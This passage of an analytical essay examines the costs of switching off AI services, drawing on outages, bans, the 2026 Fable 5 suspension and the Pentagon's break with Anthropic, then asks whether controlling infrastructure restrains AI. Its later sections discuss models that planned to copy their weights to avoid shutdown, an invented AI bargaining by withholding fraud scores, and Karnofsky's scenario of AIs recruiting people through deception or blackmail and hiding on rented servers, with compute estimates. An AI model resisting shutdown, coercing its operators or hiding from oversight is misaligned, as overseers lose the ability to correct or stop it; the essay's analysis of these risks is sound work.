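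Few other organisations seem to have needed Parler to do their work, and its users could go to Gab, Telegram or half a dozen other sites. Cursor's customers use it for their jobs, and when OpenAI explained why it was giving the maximum notice, it said its decision would hurt them most. This is weak evidence that providers give more time to customers whom many others need, because OpenAI also had its own sales to think about.

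The law offers such a customer limited help. Rothstein found that the public interest weighed against Parler, and in a case about a hospital or payment service the same test would presumably favour keeping the service on. But a court normally asks first whether the customer is likely to win, which is difficult if the contract lets the host suspend it immediately. Under the rules of the federal appeals court that covers Seattle, a customer with a weaker but serious claim can get an injunction if it would suffer much more without one than the host would with one, so long as irreparable harm is likely and the injunction is in the public interest. The public's need for the service could therefore decide a close case, but it probably wouldn't make up for a hopeless claim. The European Union's rules on changing cloud provider protect customers who leave a provider, not those whom a provider drops,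 as The Next Web points out.

A supplier may also be unable to choose how much notice it gives. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the US government's order in June 2026, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 therefore didn't have the days or weeks that Parler, Windsurf and Cursor had to look for alternatives.

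## What does society lose when its AI is switched off?

When an AI service stops, the cost to the people who relied on it changes over time. At first they have nothing in its place. Then they pay to move to a replacement, and from then on they lose only the difference between the two. If the service is gone for T days and the move takes t of those days, then

loss = (d × t) + m + g × (T − t)

Here d is the daily cost of having no system, m is the one-off cost of moving to another, and g is the daily cost of using a worse one. Suppose a firm loses $10,000 a day without its AI. Installing another system takes five days and $20,000, and the new system's poorer results cost the firm $500 a day. Over a year the firm loses $50,000 while it has no system, $20,000 on the move and $180,000 from poorer results, or $250,000 in all. Multiplying the first day's loss by 365 would give $3.65 million. In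 Keohane and Nye's terms, d reflects the firm's sensitivity, while m and g reflect its vulnerability.

Researchers estimate these losses in three ways. They study what people do during outages and bans, ask people how much money they would want to go without AI, and look at what it takes to install a substitute. Each method covers only part of the formula.

### The first few hours

Outages provide the best evidence on d, because users don't choose when they happen and have little time to adapt. Much of the research concerns share trading, which leaves detailed records. Singapore Management University describes a study by Professor Lin and his co-authors, who found that during ChatGPT outages, trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

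Lin compares this with earlier research on power cuts, which found that share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a cut that affected 0.5% of American electricity customers. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is as important to traders as electricity, because a ChatGPT outage can reach every user at once, while those power cuts reached few customers.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looked only at small private investors. During AI outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and they made 6.3% fewer trades in a typical five-minute interval. The result held up when outages shorter than half an hour were excluded.

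A trade missed during an outage may happen an hour later, and even one that never happens isn't necessarily a loss to society. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds that didn't. The paper used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. Other investment companies gained nothing significant from adopting it. If the hedge funds lost AI for good, some of those extra returns would presumably go to the investors they trade against.

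An outage at one company is also weak evidence of the effects of losing AI altogether, because a trader can open Claude when ChatGPT fails. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages at Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the end of March until April 28, 2023. Two teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences:

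effect of the ban = (change in Italy) − (change in similar countries)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days after Italy banned ChatGPT with the same days a week earlier. Experienced Italian programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose too. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise.

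*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for beginners, whose productivity fell by 15.2% during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced users' productivity did not change significantly. The two studies cover different periods, and beginners might have worked more for a few days and then got stuck. Neither study tested that explanation, so the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

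The ban also left other AI tools available, including Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The ban therefore shows only the effect of losing one chatbot when people could easily find others. That chatbot was also far weaker than the coding agents of 2026, so the episode is mostly of historical interest.

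Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used share prices to estimate how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected the country's whole economy, and WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) presents their results as evidence that the ban hurt businesses. Share prices depend on what investors expect as well as on what firms have already lost. If investors took the ban as a sign of stricter regulation to come, prices would have fallen even if no firm was hurt by losing ChatGPT that month.

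### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a cleaner test because it applied to every customer and nobody could get round it. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the US government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The technique got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It left the model unchanged and added a classifier, a smaller program that detects such requests and sends them to the older Opus 4.8.

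In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured what programmers lost. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, normally records which model helped write a change, so Hua could identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 had solved 80.0% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test, and Opus 4.8 had solved 69.2%.

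The developers switched models within a day. During the three days when Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) named it. During the suspension only 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Their output did not fall during the suspension, when they opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the launch and 5.2 afterwards.

Hua also measured the share of pull requests that projects accepted (merged) within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, after subtracting the change among the other developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight harm to a modest benefit. Of the many variations Hua tried, only one showed a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points. Five other model upgrades in 2026 didn't raise the share.

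This is good evidence that g was small for these developers, but it has limits. They had merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua examined, the authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Merging therefore shows that the author was satisfied, and reaching that point may have taken longer with the weaker model. Three days is also too short for anyone to come to rely on a model.

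Hua's explanation is that programmers mostly give AI agents work that the older model could already do. Hua cites an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, in which more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work.

After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the same developers' pull requests named it. The low share may reflect new restrictions as well as indifference. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance until July 7 and would then have to use credits. The new classifier also flagged some legitimate coding tasks.

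### What people would accept to go without

Surveys can put a price on losses that leave no trace on GitHub or the stock market. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, researchers asked representative samples of American adults how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The average among users rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The number of users rose from 98 million to 115 million, which gives a yearly value of

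$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion

The equivalent figure for 2025 was $116 billion. But the median user in 2026 said they would give up every chatbot for a month for $11.40. If all 115 million users valued AI at that amount, the total would be under $16 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that a small number of users get most of the value.

The economist Avinash Collis has presented figures showing that 55.9% of users would refuse $1 to give up AI tools for a month, and 12.2% would refuse $400. Losing AI would be a minor nuisance for most users, but about one in eight value a month of access at more than the price of any ordinary subscription.

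The retirement of GPT-4o shows that a better model may not satisfy everyone in the second group. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Many of them had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and GPT-5's higher test scores did not make up for losing it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that is still several hundred thousand people.

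A survey like this misses any loss that people don't know they would suffer. Cardholders would ask for nothing in return for giving up Ant's fraud model, because they have never heard of it. Respondents also imagine going without while everyone else carries on as usual. If all chatbots stopped at once, a translator might lose less, because her competitors would lose them too, but a hospital that relied on several suppliers might lose much more. The answers also leave out employers' losses, except where workers share them.

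### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US defence department's break with Anthropic is the most detailed case of moving to a substitute. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

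Claude ran inside Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that organises intelligence and helps identify targets. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, warning that this was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that programmers had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Any new system would need certification for classified networks, which one contractor expected to take 12 to 18 months. Staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel for some tasks. Others were deliberately slow to switch because they expected the two sides to settle, so the time the Pentagon took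 partly reflects reluctance.

The change took a little over seven months, and accounts of it conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that sources told the BBC in early October that Claude was part of Maven and had still been in use the week before. The Pentagon then announced that it had stopped using Claude.

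Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar works for a Pentagon supplier and Michael was in charge of the change, so both had reasons to play down any loss. Michael conceded, however, that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

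The case provides a lot of evidence about t and m but very little about d, because the Pentagon kept using Claude throughout the transition, including in operations against Iran. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off in February and had done so, Maven's users would have worked for weeks or months with whatever Palantir could assemble. An orderly replacement costs money and annoys people, but an abrupt shutoff could have left the military without a tool it was using in a war.

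The ban may not be permanent. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government was still opposing that request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How many firms use AI, and what their staff forget

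Few civilian organisations use AI as heavily as the Pentagon. The US Census Bureau found that about 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. The share depends heavily on how it is measured. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put it at 11% in November 2025, counting only AI used to produce goods and services in the previous two weeks and giving more weight to firms with more employees.

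Firms can also use AI without depending on it. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The share of their firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% in a year, but more than 80% of the executives reported no change in sales per employee over three years. A firm whose sales have not benefited from AI probably wouldn't lose many sales if the AI stopped. However, the average doesn't reflect firms like Ant, where one model affects every payment.

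Dependence can also grow without any increase in use, if people forget how to do the work themselves. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

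If the AI caused the fall, a centre that lost the AI would do worse than if it had never installed it. In the formula, g would grow while the AI stayed in use, because the alternative would be getting worse. The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall, since the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. It also doesn't show how quickly the skill would return with practice.

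It is harder to tell whether programmers lose skills. Beginners' slow recovery after Italy's ban could equally mean that they had lost skills, that they never had them, or that their projects had stalled.

### Where another model can take over, and where none can

How easily users can switch depends on how much they have built around the model and how many of them need to move at once.

| What stops | Nearest replacement | Time to switch | Main difficulty |
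|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for programming | Opus 4.8 | Under a day | Little visible in output |
| Mythos 5, for security research | Fable 5 | Under a day | Safeguards block much of the work |
| Claude, in Maven | ChatGPT, Grok | About seven months | Rebuilding and certification |
| AI help with colonoscopies | A doctor working alone | None | Skill may have faded |
| ChatGPT, for all its users | Claude, Gemini | Minutes for one person | Too few accelerators |

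Mythos 5 is in the table because, when Anthropic restored Fable 5 to everyone, it offered Mythos 5 only to a limited number of vetted American organisations. Everyone else had to use Fable 5, which redirects or refuses many security tasks.

None of the studies could detect the problem in the last row, because in each of them people moved to a service that had room for them. When Fable 5 stopped, Anthropic could presumably run Opus 4.8 on the same machines, but if OpenAI's data centers stopped, the machines would be unavailable too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s to serve its users in 2025, and that Anthropic's entire fleet was equivalent to about 1.2 million at the end of that year. Moving everyone from ChatGPT to Claude would have taken about 70% of that fleet, which Anthropic needed for its own customers and research. Other companies would absorb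 some of the demand, but many users would probably get a smaller model or none.

In card payments, people can't take over from the software. Mastercard's system helps assess 143 billion transactions a year, or about 4,500 a second. If a person spent one minute on each, the job would need about 1.2 million full-time staff, and shoppers wouldn't wait that long for an answer. A bank that wants a fallback has to have a second automated system running before the first one fails, as Ant does with its two older models.

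## Does control of the infrastructure outweigh the AI's position?

A payment company can switch off its AI and carry on trading if it has an older model in reserve. Without one, doing so might stop the business within a day. Whether the ability to switch off the AI gives anyone power depends on what the AI system, its developer and the people who rely on it would each lose.

### What an AI loses

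When an operator stops a model, its instances end but its weights stay on disk. The system loses only what the instances had that isn't stored in the weights, such as unsaved memory, half-finished tasks and a role in other people's work. That role may be the hardest to recover. The programmers Hua tracked used Fable 5 much less after the June suspension than before.

The loss of its infrastructure gives people leverage over an AI system only if the system has aims that stopping would frustrate. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* gives the usual reason to expect such aims, which is that a system with a continuing task will often do better at it by preventing its operator from shutting it down. In tests, some models have planned to copy their own weights or taken other steps to avoid shutdown, but the situations were often artificial, which makes it hard to tell whether the models had any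 lasting aim.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI without long-term goals would have little reason to protect itself, but also less reason to seize resources. So the systems people would most want to deter are probably the ones with the most to lose. But a system that didn't care about surviving could still do great damage, and the threat of switching it off wouldn't restrain it.

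### What a day's stoppage costs everyone else

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A month earlier, Reuters reported from a single source that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Neither figure is confirmed, but they give a rough daily loss if everything stopped:

- OpenAI: $70 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $190 million
- Anthropic: $65 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $180 million

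A single day would probably cost less than $180 million, because many subscribers have already paid for the month. Anthropic would still have to pay its bills, including a reported $41 million or so a day to SpaceX for data centers. After a few weeks, the loss could grow as customers settled in with competitors. The nineteen-day suspension in June must have cost Anthropic far less than the $3.4 billion it would have lost at $180 million a day, because its other models kept running.

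The survey that valued chatbots at $172 billion a year to Americans implies that users would lose about $470 million a day without them, or $43 million if every user valued them only as much as the median user does. These estimates cover one country and leave out most losses to employers, so we can't tell from them whether society as a whole would lose more than the developers. But the losses would be spread very differently. The median American user would lose about 37 cents a day, and few people would organise a campaign over that. A developer losing $180 million a day would fight back, and it also has the easiest access to the switch.

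### A bargain over payment screening

Ant's fraud model can't withhold its scores or ask for anything. Suppose a similar system could do both, and wanted the payment company to buy it computing time for some purpose of its own. The figures in this example are invented.

The company earns $100,000 a day while the system works. It loses $60,000 a day with no screening, because of fraud and lost customers, and earns $90,000 a day with an older model. The system gets nothing while it is off. In thousands of dollars a day, Nash's formula gives the system

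x = (100 − b) / 2

where b is what the company earns on average during the stoppage. If the stoppage lasts T days and the company needs t of them to get a replacement working, then

b = (−60 × t + 90 × (T − t)) / T

With a five-day wait and a 30-day stoppage, b is 65 and the system gets 17.5. The table shows the system's share of the $100,000 in other cases.

| Replacement | Both expect a 5-day stoppage | 30 days | One year |
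|---|---|---|---|
| Older model already running | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ready in 5 days | 80 | 17.5 | 6 |
| Ready in 180 days | 80 | 80 | 42 |

The two sides split the money equally when b is zero, which happens when the time the company can hold out (T) is five-thirds of the time it needs to replace the system (t). To get more than half, a company that can replace the system in five days must be able to hold out for more than about eight days, and one that needs 180 days must be able to hold out for more than 300. A company with an older model already running is the stronger side from the start.

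The formula assumes that both sides lose something every day. A system with no deadline might lose nothing from a pause, and in the bargaining model of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, a side that loses less by waiting gets more. The company would then have to threaten a permanent stop, and the one-year column is the closest guide to that case. A system whose task was due that week would be in a much weaker position.

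If the system makes no demands, as in Ant's case, there is nothing to bargain over. The same figures then show what the company would lose by switching the system off as a precaution, which is $10,000 a day with an older model running and $160,000 a day with nothing in its place.

### The case for the plug-holders

The simplest argument that control of the infrastructure outweighs the AI's position is that stopping an AI is quick. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the US government's order in June, and it complied. Legal obstacles and backup generators matter most when the people in charge of a system can't or won't stop it, or when it is running somewhere they don't know about. The argument from speed is a good one for AI that gets its leverage from its position, because an embedded system has to be reachable by its customers and so can't easily hide.

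Another argument is that an AI can't wreck the power grid without wrecking itself. AI Impacts uses this argument against the fear that an advanced AI might kill everyone at once. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and the knowledge to make new ones is spread among a few firms around the world, much of it in engineers' heads. An AI might work out how to do all this, but it couldn't be sure without practising, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice a hidden aim. It could instead try to win over the workers it needed, but it would have to win over all of them.

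This resembles the rower in Angell's example, who can't throw the bailer overboard without drowning too. The argument is fairly convincing against a threat to destroy everything, although a reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it exaggerates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions. For instance, an AI might run on existing chips and fuel while it learned. The argument doesn't work against smaller threats. A system that withheld fraud scores for a day would hurt merchants and shoppers without affecting its own electricity supply, and an embedded AI would be more likely to make this kind of threat.

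The people who control the infrastructure can also switch to older or rival models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants the world to stop building AI before it becomes too powerful to control. Even so, its essay *Takeover Not Required* acknowledges that AI makes it cheaper to change suppliers, because it can convert old data and rebuild software that used to tie a firm to one product. MIRI still expects the most capable system to end up running much of the economy, since customers keep moving to whichever is best. In 2026, however, several companies had models close to the frontier, and coding tools such as Cursor offered a choice of them. Switching works for one model at a time, but it fails if so many customers need to move at once that the rivals run out of accelerators.

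### Would the plug-holders act?

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that companies control the switch and are reluctant to turn off their own revenue. It says that when companies saw their models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident: the model was too incompetent to succeed, or the test was contrived.

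The companies' record has improved somewhat since. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Both decisions put future income at risk, but neither withdrew a product that customers were paying for, which would be a harder test of a company's willingness to stop.

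*Can't we just unplug it?* raises a different question, which is who "we" are, since everyone a shutdown would harm has some reason to oppose it. Engineers also design systems to keep running when a part fails or someone deliberately cuts the power to some of the machines. This ordinary reliability work makes a system harder to stop, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Having more parties who can shut down AI makes a shutdown more likely if any one of them can do it alone, and less likely if all of them must act. With five parties, each independently 50% likely to act, the chance of a shutdown is 97% in the first case and 3% in the second. A closed model running in one data center is close to the first case, since its developer, its host or the building's operator could stop it. Stopping every advanced model in the world is close to the second.

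Governments may hesitate for the same reason as companies. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that a country one or two years ahead of its rivals would have a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while one only a month or two ahead would have none. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he doubts that a treaty would help, because each side would fear that the other was about to race ahead.

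Epoch AI's four-month gap is between open-weight and closed models, not between countries. But a Chinese company makes one of the strongest open-weight models, so the American lead may be closer to Aschenbrenner's second case, in which he expected a country to press on regardless. Even so, a US government order in June took one of the leading American models offline for 19 days. Competition doesn't seem to rule out a short interruption, although a long pause that let a rival catch up would be much harder to accept.

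### When would anyone decide to stop?

MIRI's main objection concerns timing. Today's systems aren't powerful enough to justify a shutdown, and although later ones may be, some experts will always be willing to argue that one more step is safe. Meanwhile, more lives and jobs depend on the systems, so stopping them does more harm with each generation.

The essay recounts that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics warned that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and endanger lives, and the country settled for voluntarily dimming the lights for one minute. The original plan failed even though supporting it didn't require anyone to believe in a disputed danger.

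Some arithmetic shows why a growing cost matters. If p is the chance that a system will cause serious harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of a precautionary stop that would prevent it, then stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C

For the invented payment company, a five-day stop costs $50,000 with an older model running and $800,000 without one. If the chance of harm is 1%, the company should stop when the harm would exceed $5 million in the first case and $80 million in the second. So a company without an older model in reserve would ignore warnings that a better-prepared one would act on. It would ignore even more if other people would bear most of the harm.

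The essay also describes a hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die every week. But the hospital could usually go back to the previous model instead. If that model saved 190 patients a week, withdrawing the new one would mean ten more deaths a week, which is still terrible but might be worth accepting to avoid a serious danger. Programmers did much the same when Fable 5 stopped, and their output didn't fall.

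MIRI's objection is therefore much more persuasive against a plan to shut down all advanced AI than against a plan to withdraw one model. It would also apply to a single model if the developer's earlier models might have the same fault, because customers would then have no safe model from that developer to go back to.

### A system that never has to threaten

In MIRI's view, a dangerous AI might never need to demand anything. Its essay describes two investment firms that use equally good trading AIs. One has a team study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably trades better than people do, the second firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. Competition therefore pushes firms to hand over control, and the AI gains authority because it is useful. Nash's formula does not apply here, because the two sides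 are never in dispute.

The example leaves out less time-consuming ways to keep control. Ant caps the share of payments on which its fraud model can intervene, instead of asking a person to approve each score. An automatic limit like that takes no time and would contain a system that suddenly misbehaved, but people could still gradually raise it because the system had done well.

Aschenbrenner calls an extreme form of this problem "handing off trust". He expected that by the end of the decade people would be trying to oversee billions of superhuman AI agents, like first graders supervising people with several doctorates. Developers trained the models of 2024 partly by having people rate their answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Developers had no reliable way to guarantee that a superhuman system would obey even a basic rule, such as not copying itself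 off its server. Aschenbrenner says he is optimistic that this problem can be solved. If nobody solves it, people could still be able to shut the systems down but have no way of knowing when they should.

This is less of a problem for narrow systems, whose owners can judge them by results. Ant can see whether chargebacks are rising without following its model's reasoning. But results are a poor guide to a system that performs well because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

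Experts disagree about whether AI will get that far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three groups. The first expects AI to replace people in many tasks without overturning the existing order. If it is right, the main problem for the people who control the infrastructure will be the cost of switching. The second expects people to lose control of superintelligence, in which case the off switch would fail when it was needed most. The third expects the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate everyone else and keep control of its own AI, so the off switch would still work but very few people would hold it.

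### Persuasion and hidden servers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers whether people could stop an AI takeover by unplugging the servers. He grants that this possibility would make a takeover harder but doesn't find it very reassuring. In his scenario, the AIs recruit people through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. These allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities see only human customers. The AIs might also appear to be working normally while using their company's machines for their own plans.

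Karnofsky believes that a fairly modest amount of property safe from shutdown could hold a huge population of AIs. On current hardware this seems doubtful. His estimate of several hundred million copies assumes that each needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of what an H100 can do at best:

300 million copies ÷ 10 copies per H100 = 30 million H100s

That is more computing power than the whole world had at the end of 2025, and it would draw about 33 GW. Ten thousand copies would need only 1,000 H100s and about 1 MW, which an ally could plausibly hide in a rented building. That many skilled workers could do a lot of harm, but humans would far outnumber them. Karnofsky was writing about the mid-2030s, and better chips and software could change the calculation.

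An embedded AI may not need secret allies, because its users may defend it openly. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that emotional attachment and misplaced concern for AI welfare will create perhaps as much resistance to unplugging as economic dependence does. In one small example, complaints from GPT-4o's users delayed its retirement by six months, and nobody has shown that the model encouraged them.

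## How much of its own infrastructure does AI already design and run?

The companies that control AI's infrastructure now use AI to write its software, design its chips and cool its buildings. How much control this gives the AI depends on what it may do without a person's approval. An AI system advises when it proposes an action that a person must carry out. It acts under approval when it does the work itself but a person must agree before the result takes effect. It acts alone when the result takes effect at once, so people can only set limits beforehand or correct mistakes afterwards.

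### Software

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Google puts AI's share of its own new code at 75%. Nobody outside the two companies has checked these figures, and earlier claims of this kind were disputable. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, several articles reported that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes this.

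The gain in output is harder to measure than the share. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower.

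Engineers set the goals and review the results, so Claude mostly acts under approval. A second copy of Claude also checks each proposed change for bugs before the change can merge. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The reviewer is useful, but it may share some blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

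Human review could weaken without anyone deciding to end it. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing other people's code would need a full working day to review eight times as much. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Hua's sample of pull requests suggests that review may already be limited outside the AI companies.

### Research on AI

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

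Its experiments show more clearly where Claude is strong. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model as much as possible, and the code must still pass every correctness check. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

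In one experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

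Evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Since Anthropic picked only moments when a person had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

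### Searching for better code

AI does best when a computer can score its attempts, and Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve around that. The program improves other programs by trial and selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A programmer writes instructions, supplies a first version of the code, and provides an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt.
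2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier attempts from a database and asks language models to change them.
3. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best correct versions go into the database, and the next round starts from there.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

Google used it to improve Borg, the system that decides which machine in its data centers runs each job. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines:

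score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 8 processors and 128 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125 and scores −4.875, so Borg picks the first machine. The second would have been left with 112 GB of free memory but only 4 free processors.

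Google tested the formula in a simulator and on recent data that the search had not used, then introduced it everywhere. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It can do little damage because Borg first rules out any machine that can't run the job. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict its behaviour.

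The formula now ranks machines without anyone's approval, but AlphaEvolve doesn't run it. If Google switched off all its AI models, Borg would go on using the formula. Most code and chips that AI helps to design would also keep working without it, whereas Ant's fraud model is useful only while it is running.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of the code that trains Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If f is the share of training time that this piece used to take, then

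f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, and therefore f ≈ 0.05

The large gain applied to only 5% of the work, so it made little difference overall. The bigger saving may have been in engineers' time, since days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work.

In hardware, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. TPU designers checked and adopted the change, but the software that turns circuit descriptions into chips had independently made the same saving.

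By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of chips, but gives no figure for the saving. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the amount of extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%.

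All these problems have a score that a computer can calculate. AlphaEvolve is much less useful for problems where someone has to build something to see whether it works.

### Who arranges the blocks on a chip?

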